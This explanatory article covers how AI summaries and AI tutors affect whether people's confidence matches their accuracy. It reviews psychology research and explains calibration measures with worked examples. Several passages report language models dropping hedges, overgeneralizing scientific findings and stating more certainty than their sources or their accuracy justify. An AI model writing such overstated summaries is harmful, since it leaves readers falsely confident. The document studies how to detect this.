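# How AI summaries and AI tutoring affect whether people's confidence matches what is true

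## What it means for confidence to track the truth

An AI summary is a short text that a language model composes from longer sources, such as a news story, a medical paper or a page of search results. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. An AI tutor is a chatbot that explains a subject, sets exercises and answers a learner's questions. Both are now common. Search engines show AI summaries above their links, office software offers to condense documents and email, and students take their homework to general chatbots and to tutoring products that schools buy. People come away from these tools with beliefs and some degree of confidence in them. Psychologists call the match between that confidence and how often the person is right *calibration*.

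Weather forecasting is a simple example. If it rains on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on only half of those days, the forecaster is overconfident, and if it rains on 90% of them, underconfident. One day's weather can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so measuring calibration requires many judgments.

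Suppose that two students, Ana and Ben, take a 100-question practice test before an exam and write their confidence beside each answer. Each gets 60 right. Ben writes 80% beside every answer. Ana writes 95% beside the answers that turn out right and about 57% beside those that turn out wrong, which also averages about 80%. Both are overconfident by 20 points, but Ana can use her ratings to decide which chapters to reread, while Ben can't because his are all the same. Ana's confidence shows *discrimination*, meaning that it separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Someone can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination, like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning in a city where it rains on 30% of days.

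Most people fall between Ana and Ben. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people tend to be more confident when their answers are correct, but that the confidence they state is higher than their accuracy. Language models show the same pattern when a user asks them to give their confidence as a percentage.

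Confidence matters because people act on it. It affects whether a reader opens the source behind a summary, whether a student does another problem, and whether somebody who doesn't know the answer admits it or asks. False confidence can also make people turn down good help. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) had participants guess from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but many were reluctant to use it. Sieck and Arkes attributed this partly to participants' overconfidence in their intuition. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a similar result from an experiment with 249 people, in which those who overrated their competence tended to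 dismiss AI advice that they should have taken.

### Why outside help disturbs self-judgment

People estimate how much they know from cues such as how familiar a topic feels, how quickly something comes to mind, and what others seem to know. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that these estimates can be too high. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of these things work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again, this time lower.

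Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. A later estimate from their data puts the drop at about half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized effect. The traditional explanation is that people know the outline of a thing (a zipper has teeth, and a slider that joins them) and mistake that for knowing the mechanism. Writing out an explanation exposes the gap, but people can read one without noticing it.

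People can make a similar error when they hear that others understand something. Brown University (2016) describes experiments in which Sloman and Rabb told participants about phenomena such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, without explaining any of them. Participants who heard that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding higher, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. The ratings were low throughout and the increase was small, but it recurred across different versions of the study.

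Another cue is *fluency*, the ease with which a person reads a text or arrives at an answer. Gaviria and Corredor summarize research in which harder material led to lower *judgments of learning*, which are learners' estimates of how much they will remember. The cue was accurate in that research, because people did recall the harder material less well. Fluency misleads people when something feels easier but they are no better at it. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) ran six experiments with 2,225 people who watched others perform skills such as throwing darts and doing the moonwalk. The more people watched, the more they believed they could do it too, but their performance did not improve. Language models may mislead readers in a similar way, because they write easy-to-read prose whether or not the content is right.

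The older research closest to AI help concerns search engines. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil published nine experiments on how searching online changes people's sense of their own knowledge. Participants who had looked up explanations for one set of questions rated their ability to answer questions on other topics higher than people who had relied on memory did. Flanagin and Lew (2023), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, give the example of searching about lunar phases and then judging one's knowledge of American history.

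Fisher, Goddu and Keil checked whether participants had misread the question as asking what they could find out rather than what they knew, and reported that this did not explain the effect. That misreading would fit the experience of a writer for the British Psychological Society, who looked up why golf balls have dimples and felt no more knowledgeable about anything else, only reminded of how quickly a phone could supply other answers.

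A more serious gap is that the 2015 experiments never scored anyone's answers, as Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*. The experiments show that confidence rose, but not that it rose above ability. Pieschl had begun to fill this gap in 2021 by collecting people's written answers. Internet users wrote better answers but also overrated them by more. Their extra confidence did not extend from the questions they had searched for to an unrelated set, although the original work's striking claim was that it did.

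Mattes and Pieschl then repeated the comparison with 166 people, who had 15 minutes each for questions such as why Swiss cheese has holes. Raters who did not know which answers came from internet users scored them from 0 to 7, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Before writing, participants' confidence exceeded their scores by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. After writing, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.25. The differences between the two conditions are small, under a fifth of a standard deviation, and are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase.

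When participants in the experiment then received the raters' scoring guide, their confidence in the internet condition matched their scores, although their answers were no better than before. So some of what looks like overconfidence is a disagreement between participants and raters about what a good explanation contains. Anyone who asks "how well do you understand this?" without saying what understanding requires is probably measuring some of that disagreement too.

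### What it is about help that does it

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, ran four experiments to find the cause of this effect. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. Pictures on the web pages made no difference. In the last experiment, participants who did not search but saw a list of results with short previews before reading ended up as confident as people who had searched. Seeing the material briefly beforehand seems to make it feel familiar and lead readers to mistake that familiarity for knowledge.

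The speed of a search also affects people's confidence. In 2021 work discussed by Flanagin and Lew, Adrian Ward found that people were more likely to misremember online information as their own knowledge when it came from a Google search than when it came from a Wikipedia page. When Ward slowed Google by 25 seconds, the inflated confidence went away. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi link the same effect to search engines' instant-answer boxes, the direct precursors of today's AI summaries.

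In their first study, Flanagin and Lew gave 178 people 15 trivia questions. One group searched immediately, another paused six seconds to think before searching, and the third typed in an answer before searching. Everyone then predicted their score on a similar quiz without a search engine. People who had typed in an answer first predicted lower scores than the rest, while the six-second pause made no difference. Speed and ease alone don't explain this result, because the immediate searchers were no more confident than those who paused. Flanagin and Lew suggest that committing to an answer makes it clear what the person knew and what the search engine supplied.

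The broadest evidence that the problem lies in help in general, not search engines in particular, is Fisher and Oppenheimer's *Harder Than You Think* (2021). Its eight experiments, with 2,440 participants, examined why people fail to notice how much they rely on outside help. Calibration improved when the help came after a delay or when people had to actively choose it. This held for factual memory, memory of past events and problem solving. A natural reading is that waiting for help or asking for it gives people time to notice that they are stuck, while immediate help does not. Product designers can control both the delay and the need to ask.

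Outside information can still improve people's judgment overall. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, an online experiment from 2008, compared answers before and after a web search. After searching, 161 wrong answers became right and 47 right answers became wrong. The share of correct answers held with high confidence rose from 62% to 96%, but the share of incorrect answers held with high confidence also rose, from 55% to 82%. Flanagin and Lew found that web access removed the most competent participants' tendency to underrate themselves, so their extra confidence was deserved.

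### How well the findings have held up

The illusion of explanatory depth is the most robust of these results. Researchers have found it in novices, experts and children, and for social policies as well as devices. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021) adds three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after they tried to explain a policy, but their political views did not become less extreme, as an earlier study had claimed they would.

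The search findings are shakier. Independent groups have reproduced the rise in confidence after searching, but where researchers scored the answers, the extra overestimation was modest or depended on how they asked the question. A direct attempt to reproduce the spillover to unrelated topics failed. Results are also inconsistent in the wider literature on "Google effects", the tendency to rely on the internet instead of remembering. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect, but individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. The pool also mixes memory tests with brain measures and ratings of one's own intelligence, so the average is a poor guide to confidence. A 2020 replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, did not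 reproduce one well-known claim from this literature, that hard questions make people think about computers.

The psychological research seems to give good reason to expect that AI help will interfere with people's judgment of what they know, but only weak grounds for predicting by how much.

### From source to confidence

Unlike the software in the search experiments, an AI product writes text as well as finding it. A reader's confidence therefore depends on the source, on how the AI words the source's claims, and on how the reader judges the AI's text. For example, the report of a 60-patient trial might conclude that a drug may reduce migraines, and an AI might summarize this as "the drug reduces migraines". A reader who finds the summary clear and well organized might take that as a sign of strong evidence and be 95% sure that the claim is true. A week later, the same reader might offer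 to explain to a friend how the drug works and be unable to do so.

Distortion entered this chain three times. First, the text overstated the source. According to the APS column, models also often leave their uncertainty out of their replies, and the probabilities they assign internally to possible answers match their accuracy better than the confidence they express. Second, the reader treated polish as evidence. Koch describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer AI explanations raised confidence in the answers without making anyone better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Third, the reader mistook the AI's knowledge for their own, as the searchers did.

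That last error is easy to miss because confidence in a claim differs from confidence in oneself. A student using a chatbot may be right to feel 95% sure of an answer but badly wrong to expect 95% in an exam without it. Researchers therefore distinguish an *aided score*, earned while the AI is available, from an *unaided score*, earned after losing access to it. Koch argues that AI improves what people produce faster than it improves their understanding, and that people judge themselves by what they produce. Koch bases this proposal on other people's studies and concedes that the direct evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks, mainly logic problems, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office workers.

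Errors along the chain can also cancel out. A reader who distrusts AI may discount an overstated summary and end up with about the right level of confidence. But when the summary is accurate, the same habit will leave that reader underconfident.

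## Choosing the confidence question and scoring the answers

If a developer asks users of an AI product how confident they are, some will think of the answer on the screen, some of the chatbot, and some of how they would do without it. The first step in testing the product is therefore to decide which kind of confidence to measure. Users could rate their confidence in an answer they gave with AI help, in the AI's own answer, in what they will know later without the AI, or in how much the AI helped. They may judge one of these well and another poorly.

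Clara, an imagined chemistry student, does 20 homework problems with an AI tutor. Before working through each problem, she reads the tutor's solution and rates how likely it is to be right. Her ratings average 95%, but only 16 of the 20 solutions are right. She catches two of the four mistakes as she works and hands in 18 correct answers. Her confidence in these final answers averages 90%, which matches her score. A week later she takes a 20-question test without the tutor, expecting to get 16 right, and gets 10. She also thinks the tutor saved her 40 minutes, though a similar problem set took her only 5 minutes longer when she did it alone.

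| What the confidence is about | Clara's estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers with AI help | 90% right | 90% right |
| The AI's own answers | 95% right | 80% right |
| What she knows later without the AI | 80% right | 50% right |
| How much the AI helped | 40 minutes saved | 5 minutes saved |

A developer who looked only at Clara's homework answers would conclude that she was perfectly calibrated. Which target to measure depends on what people do after using the product. An accountant who always has the software open needs to judge the AI's answers and the finished work. A student facing an exam, or somebody who reads a summary and later repeats its claims to a friend, needs to judge what they can do unaided. The question has to be worded so that people can't mistake which target it is about. "How many of ten questions on this topic would you get right tomorrow, without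 AI or notes?" is clearer than "How well do you know this topic?", which doesn't specify whether the AI will be available.

Asking an AI how sure it is may not help people judge its answer. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2, whether they could solve problems in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, then compared the replies with the models' actual results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When questions on which every model agreed were left out, a model's confidence had almost no relation to its performance, and its self-assessment matched another model's results about as well as its own. Newer models have since come out, and the test allowed only yes-or-no replies, but developers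 who plan to show users a model's stated confidence should first check it against the model's actual results.

### How much the AI helped

How much the AI helped is the hardest of these targets to score, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with the AI and without it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore compared group averages, in three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. They used 24 tasks that people could finish alone in under five minutes. Half were easier versions of the other half, such as naming one Olympic medalist instead of five, or adding two numbers instead of seven.

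In the first study, participants could use a chatbot if they wanted to, and did so on 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked what they would prefer, chose AI for only 33%.

In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take them, and 1,001 did the tasks, either alone or with the chatbot. The predictors expected to need 99 seconds alone and 43.3 with the AI, a saving of 55.7 seconds. People actually took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 with the AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be chance. The predictions for working alone were about right, so almost all of the error came from overestimating how fast people would be with the AI. Predictors who imagined getting help from another participant expected to save only about 11 seconds.

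Writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than dealing with the reply. On the easy versions, the AI made people 10 seconds slower. On some harder ones, it made them faster, saving about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review and 81 on rewriting a long text. The study therefore provides little evidence about longer work.

Predictions of effort were also too favorable to the AI, but for a different reason. On a seven-point scale, people expected the AI to reduce effort by 0.90 points, but the actual reduction was 0.62. They accurately predicted how little effort the tasks would take with the AI but overestimated how hard the tasks would be without it. A developer who asks only "how much did this help?" can't tell the two kinds of error apart, so it is better to ask for separate estimates with and without the AI and subtract one from the other.

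Yu and colleagues conclude from their third study that using the AI made people's judgment of its speed worse. They randomly assigned 592 people to do two tasks with the AI, do two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire, and then gave everyone two easy tasks that they could do with or without the AI. People who had started with the AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started alone. They also agreed less with the statement that working alone was faster, although on average it was.

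The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence from the second study. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale after finishing the tasks and did not predict any times, so the result shows a shift in opinion but not how many seconds anyone was off. People who had just chosen the AI may also have been defending their choice. In the second study, the predictions and the real times came largely from different people, so they show that the average prediction was wrong but not how many individuals were wrong. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an older model that people had to prompt for each task, and they copied 41% of their prompts from the instructions. A tool that could already read the document or homework page would remove some of that work.

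### Probabilities, total scores and five-point scales

Once the target is clear, the developer has to choose how people will state their confidence. The most informative way is to ask for a probability after every answer: "How likely is it that your answer is right, from 0 to 100%?" Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition* that a confidence rating of 4 means little outside the experiment it came from, but researchers can compare a probability of 0.7 with how often the person is right. Ratings for each answer also show whether people are surer when they are right. However, the questions take time, and stopping to rate every answer may make people more careful than they would be at home. Participants also need to know that a guess has a 50% chance of being right on a true-or-false question and a 25% chance on one with four options.

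A quicker alternative is to ask for a total, such as "How many of the 20 questions did you get right?" Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, used predictions of this kind from 665 economics students in Moscow, who estimated their exam grade out of 100 after finishing the first half. The average prediction, 38.6, was very close to the average grade, 39.8, but individual students were often well off, with a standard deviation of 13 points in the difference between prediction and grade.

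Asking people to estimate their total score can show overconfidence, but not discrimination, which is how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Ana and Ben, the two students who each got 60 of 100 practice questions right, would both estimate 80, although only Ana knew which answers to doubt. Fleming and Lau add that a single rating doesn't reveal why somebody misjudges themselves. A person who overrates their memory may be unaware of its failures or just reluctant to give a low number. An accurate estimate may also be a lucky guess.

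The Moscow exams also show that rewarding accurate predictions can distort them. Students earned a bonus point if their prediction was within three points of their grade. On the last exam of the year, many predicted a grade near 25, the pass mark, because the bonus could then turn a 24 into a pass. Magnus and Peresetsky left that exam out of their analysis.

A five-point scale is the easiest confidence question to answer but the hardest to interpret. In one experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models stand in for human readers. The models chose which of four ranges an energy forecast's error was likely to fall in and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With the basic data, they were right 35.8% of the time and their confidence averaged 3.33. With more data and an AI-written explanation, they were right 39.2% of the time, a difference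 that could be chance, and their confidence averaged 3.92. The ratings show that confidence rose while accuracy barely changed, but we can't tell whether 3.33 was already too high for someone who is right about a third of the time, because the points on the scale don't correspond to how often an answer is right.

Researchers sometimes get around this by subtracting scores on one scale from ratings on another, as Mattes and Pieschl did with their internet users. This works only if a confidence rating of 5 means the same as a score of 5 from the people marking the answers. Asking for probabilities avoids the problem when the aim is to find out whether confidence is too high, and not just higher than before.

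### Scoring the level of confidence

Suppose a developer gives one group of readers articles and another group AI summaries of the same articles, then asks both groups true-or-false questions. Readers mark each answer as either 50% sure, meaning a guess, or 90% sure. Each group gives 100 answers.

- Source readers mark 60 answers at 50%, of which 30 are right, and 40 at 90%, of which 36 are right.
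- Summary readers mark 20 answers at 50%, of which 10 are right, and 80 at 90%, of which 60 are right.

*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. For source readers, both are 0.66, so overconfidence is 0. Summary readers answer more questions correctly (0.70), but their average confidence is 0.82, so their overconfidence is +0.12.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. Somebody who is right 80% of the time when 60% sure, and 60% of the time when 80% sure, has an overconfidence of zero if they use the two ratings equally often, even though they are right more often when they are less sure. A *calibration curve* shows these errors by plotting the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Both of the source readers' points are on the diagonal, but the summary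 readers' point for 90% confidence is below it, at 75% correct.

*Expected calibration error* reduces the curve to one number. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or *bins*, by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − aₖ|

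Here N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, fₖ is their average confidence, and aₖ is the share of them that are correct. The source readers' error is 0 and the summary readers' is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.

This measure depends on how the answers are binned. In the example of the person who was less accurate when more confident, the error is 0.20 if 60% and 80% have separate bins and 0 if they share one. The measure also tends to be too high in small samples, because it counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as error. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten answers at 80%, the share that is right will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average. With a hundred answers, the typical difference is about 3 points.

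Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on simulated image classifiers in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They applied the formula to samples of 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated classifier, sorted into 15 equal-width bins, and repeatedly got large errors. The exaggeration was worst for perfect calibration. It would therefore tend to inflate the error of the better-calibrated group more in a comparison between source readers and summary readers, making the summaries look less harmful than they are.

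Roelofs and colleagues got more accurate results from bins with equal numbers of answers than from bins of equal width. They also recommend using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence from one bin to the next. This suits a trained classifier but is risky for readers of AI text, whose most confident answers may be those the text got wrong. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a second model trained to predict accuracy from confidence, so the result depends on how good that model is. A simpler option with human participants is to offer a short list of percentages and treat each as its own bin. The developer can then simulate perfectly calibrated people giving the same number of answers to see how large an error chance alone would produce.

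Calibration error can also mislead even when the bins are right. All the answers Ana rated 95% were correct and all those she rated 57% were wrong, giving her an error of about 0.26. Ben rated every answer 80% and looks better with an error of 0.20, but his identical ratings can't help him decide what to reread.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* takes both calibration and discrimination into account. For each answer, the researcher squares the difference between the stated probability f and the outcome c, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then averages the results:

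Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − c)²

Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An answer given at 50% scores 0.25 either way, so someone who guesses every answer and reports 50% confidence each time scores 0.25 overall. Ana's score is 0.13 and Ben's is 0.28.

The Brier score also gives people a reason to be honest. Someone who thinks they have a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if they state 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they state 90%. Stating any number other than the one they believe worsens their expected score, so statisticians call the scoring rule *strictly proper*. Paying participants according to their Brier score would avoid the kind of strategic predictions that the Moscow bonus encouraged.

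In the example, the source readers' 60 guesses add 15 penalty points, their 36 right answers at 90% add 0.36, and their 4 wrong answers at 90% add 3.24, for a total of 18.6, or 0.186 per answer. For the summary readers, the same three parts are 5, 0.6 and 16.2, for a total of 21.8, or 0.218 per answer. Summary readers score worse even though they got four more answers right. Splitting the score into its parts shows why.

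Among answers that share the same stated confidence f, let a be the share that are right. A little algebra shows that their average squared error is (f − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is a miscalibration penalty. The second depends on how mixed the outcomes are: it is zero if all the answers in the bin are right or all are wrong, and largest if half are right. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) shows how to split this second part again, by comparing the mixture within bins to the mixture in the whole set of answers. The result is a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

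Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − aₖ)². Despite its name, lower is better, because it measures miscalibration.
- Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − a)², where a is now the share correct over all answers. It is higher when accuracy differs more from one confidence level to another.
- Uncertainty = a(1 − a). It depends only on how many answers were right, and is largest when half were.

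| | Source readers | Summary readers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | +0.12 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.018 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0384 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2244 | 0.210 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.186 | 0.218 |

The summary readers' higher accuracy lowers their uncertainty term by about 0.014, but miscalibration adds 0.018 to their score and lower resolution adds about 0.028, so most of the harm to their score comes from lower resolution. Telling summary readers that their 90% really means 75% would fix their calibration and bring their score to 0.200, still worse than the source readers' 0.186.

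We can picture the summaries as changing 40 answers. Source readers treated these as guesses and got half right. Summary readers got 60% right, a real but small improvement, but were 90% sure of all 40. The 16 they got wrong raised the number of wrong answers given with 90% confidence from 4 to 20.

This matters if people use their confidence to decide what to check. Suppose readers look up every answer they marked at 50% and correct the wrong ones. Source readers would start with 66 right, look up 60 answers, find 30 of their 34 errors, and end up with 96 right. Summary readers would start with 70 right but look up only 20 answers, find 10 of their 30 errors, and end up with 80 right.

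*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a simple test of whether forecasts are useful, which is that resolution should exceed reliability. Source readers pass this test, but summary readers fail because their resolution (0.010) is lower than their reliability (0.018). Summary readers would have had a better Brier score if they had given 70% confidence for every answer.

### Measuring discrimination directly

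Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, but not whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong therefore has the highest possible resolution. For this reason, psychologists use other measures, which also work for five-point scales because they need only the order of the ratings.

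The most straightforward measure is the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, 0.5 means that it does no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. The curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. Source readers gave 90% confidence to 36 of their 66 right answers and 4 of their 34 wrong ones, for an area of 0.71. Summary readers gave 90% to 60 of 70 right answers and 20 of 30 wrong ones, for an area of 0.60.

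*Goodman–Kruskal gamma* uses the same pairs but ignores ties. It is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, minus the number in which the wrong one does, divided by the sum of the two. Gamma is 0.80 for source readers and 0.50 for summary readers. Ignoring ties can be misleading. A person who marks 99 answers at 90%, 29 of them wrong, and one more wrong answer at 50% gets a perfect gamma of 1. The area under the curve for the same answers is 0.52, barely better than chance. Gamma is popular in memory research, but Fleming and Lau advise against it because a general habit of giving high or low ratings can change it.

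They prefer *meta-d′* (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), which builds on d′, a measure of how well somebody can tell two kinds of thing apart, such as true and false statements. The theory behind d′ assumes that statements feel true to the person to varying degrees. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average feeling of truth for true statements and the average for false ones. Somebody who accepts 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones has a d′ of about 2.

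If a person had perfect insight into these feelings, their d′ would determine how well their confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would have produced the person's actual confidence ratings if they had perfect insight. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives *metacognitive efficiency*. If the person with a d′ of 2 has a meta-d′ of 1.4, their efficiency is 0.7, meaning that 30% of the evidence behind their answers was lost when they rated their confidence.

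This division is meant to remove the effect of difficulty. People discriminate better between their right and wrong answers when questions are easy, so an AI product that makes questions easier can improve discrimination without improving self-knowledge. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large datasets from two-choice tasks. Area under the curve, gamma and meta-d′ all rose by more than two standard deviations from the hardest to the easiest conditions. Metacognitive efficiency fell only slightly as tasks got easier.

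Rahnev also shifted people's ratings artificially towards the top of the scale. This raised the area under the curve, which Fleming and Lau had recommended as free of such influence, and lowered gamma, each by about half a standard deviation. So if an AI product raised everybody's confidence and did nothing else, discrimination might appear better by the area under the curve and worse by gamma. In the worked example, accuracy and confidence rose but both measures fell, so these measurement effects are unlikely to explain the loss.

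Metacognitive efficiency requires two-choice questions of similar difficulty, which excludes most written answers. Rahnev found that all the measures need at least 100 answers per person. Scores from two halves of the same person's data correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 answers, and at 0.86 with 100. Even with 400 answers, a person's efficiency on one day poorly predicted their efficiency on another. A reading quiz of 10 or 20 questions is too short to measure how well one reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can be used to compare groups.

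Developers who pool answers to make that comparison can be misled by differences between readers. If careful readers always write 90% and careless readers always write 50%, the pooled answers will show good discrimination, even though each reader is equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Comparing right and wrong answers within each person avoids this. The meaning of *calibration* is also worth checking in each paper, since Moran and Whiting use the word for what psychologists call discrimination.

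### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

A developer who scores a trial this way may find that the lowest scorers are the most overconfident, and conclude that the AI misleads weak students in particular. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported the same pattern in 1999. Students in the bottom quarter on a logical reasoning test scored at about the 12th percentile, but on average ranked themselves at the 68th. The best students slightly underrated themselves. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also can't tell that they lack it. Koch, who compares AI use with this *Dunning–Kruger effect*, acknowledges that its interpretation and measurement remain in dispute.

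Much of the dispute is about a statistical artefact. Suppose a large class of equally skilled students takes a 100-question test. Each has a 60% chance of getting any question right, and each correctly expects a score of 60. Because of luck, the bottom quarter will still average about 54 and seem to have overestimated themselves by 6 points, while the top quarter will average about 66 and seem to have underestimated themselves by 6, although nobody misjudged their skill. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, appears because the researcher used the same score to sort students into quarters and to calculate their errors. The bad luck that puts a student in the bottom quarter also makes their estimate look too high.

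Random numbers can produce the Dunning-Kruger effect. In The Conversation, a researcher describes giving 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random opinions of how they ranked. When they were grouped into quarters by score, the average self-rating in every quarter was about the 50th percentile, though the bottom quarter had on average outperformed only 12.5% of the others. If people also think they are better than average, as they often do, the low scorers' errors grow and the high scorers' errors shrink, which resembles Kruger and Dunning's original result.

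The limits of a scale have a similar effect. As Magnus and Peresetsky note, a student who usually scores 95 has much more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true at the bottom. A model with only random error and limits at both ends reproduced the pattern in their exam data. Their claim of a near-perfect fit deserves some caution, because the closest match required more than twice as much random error as their standard estimate. They also adjusted the predictions to make the average match the average grade each year, so the model can't be used to test whether students in general are overconfident.

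Researchers can avoid bias from regression to the mean by measuring skill on one set of questions and overconfidence on another. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) did this in *Skill and self-knowledge* with 151 current and former university students. Participants solved 48 visual puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more, rating their confidence from 1 to 4 after each. At the end they estimated their overall score and rank. Less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation between skill and overestimation of −0.43 for scores and −0.57 for ranks, so regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the pattern.

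When rating individual puzzles, however, weaker participants were less confident than stronger ones, as they should have been, and their metacognitive efficiency was no lower. McIntosh and colleagues found that the pattern in people's guesses about their totals came overwhelmingly from the test scores themselves, and concluded that it reveals little about self-knowledge. People plausibly have only a vague idea of their totals and make similar, fairly optimistic guesses whatever their skill, so low scorers' guesses are further from the truth.

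The overestimation can still do harm, because a student who wrongly expects to pass may stop studying, whatever the cause of the mistake. But the pattern alone isn't evidence that an AI tool has damaged weak students' judgment, because it would probably appear without the tool. To test for damage, a developer can measure everyone's skill beforehand, with different questions, and compare weak students who use the tool with equally weak students who don't. The finding that AI use flattens the Dunning–Kruger pattern needs a similar check, since anything that brings people's scores closer together will also shrink the differences between the quarters.

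## Checking whether a summary states more certainty than its source

A developer can first compare the product's summaries with their source texts. This is the cheapest test because it needs no participants, only pairs of documents and someone to grade them. If the summaries regularly state more certainty than their sources, readers who believe them will probably be overconfident, and the developer can start fixing the summaries before paying for a trial.

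### How a summary loses uncertainty

Consider this invented sentence from a medical paper:

> In a 12-week trial of 60 adults with chronic migraine, those taking the drug had 1.5 fewer migraine days a month than those taking a placebo, which suggests that the drug may help such patients, possibly by reducing inflammation.

A faithful summary might be: "In a small 12-week trial, adults with chronic migraine who took the drug had 1.5 fewer migraine days a month than those who took a placebo. The drug may help such patients, perhaps by reducing inflammation." An overstated one might be: "The drug prevents migraines by reducing inflammation and has few side effects."

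The overstated version drops the hedges "suggests" and "may", and turns a finding about adults with chronic migraine into a claim about migraines in general. It presents a guess about inflammation as fact. It leaves out the length of the trial and the size of the benefit, which was a day and a half a month. It also adds a remark about side effects that isn't in the source.

A grader can measure these changes by splitting each text into claims and scoring each claim 1 for an open question, 2 for a possibility, 3 for a probability or 4 for a fact.

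| Claim | Source | Faithful summary | Overstated summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants on the drug had 1.5 fewer migraine days a month | 4 | 4 | missing |
| The drug helps people with chronic migraine | 2 | 2 | 4, and now about all migraines |
| It works by reducing inflammation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It has few side effects | missing | missing | 4 |

The overstated summary raised the certainty of two claims, omitted a third and added a new one. A summary can also state less certainty than its source justifies. For example, "Researchers are studying whether the drug helps people with migraines" would lower the claim that the drug helps from 2 to 1 and omit the trial's result.

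### Overgeneralized science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for findings that became broader in the summary. They collected 4,900 summaries that 10 language models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Coders marked a text as generalized if any of its conclusions described a whole category instead of the people studied ("parental warmth is protective"), reported results in the present tense, or recommended an action.

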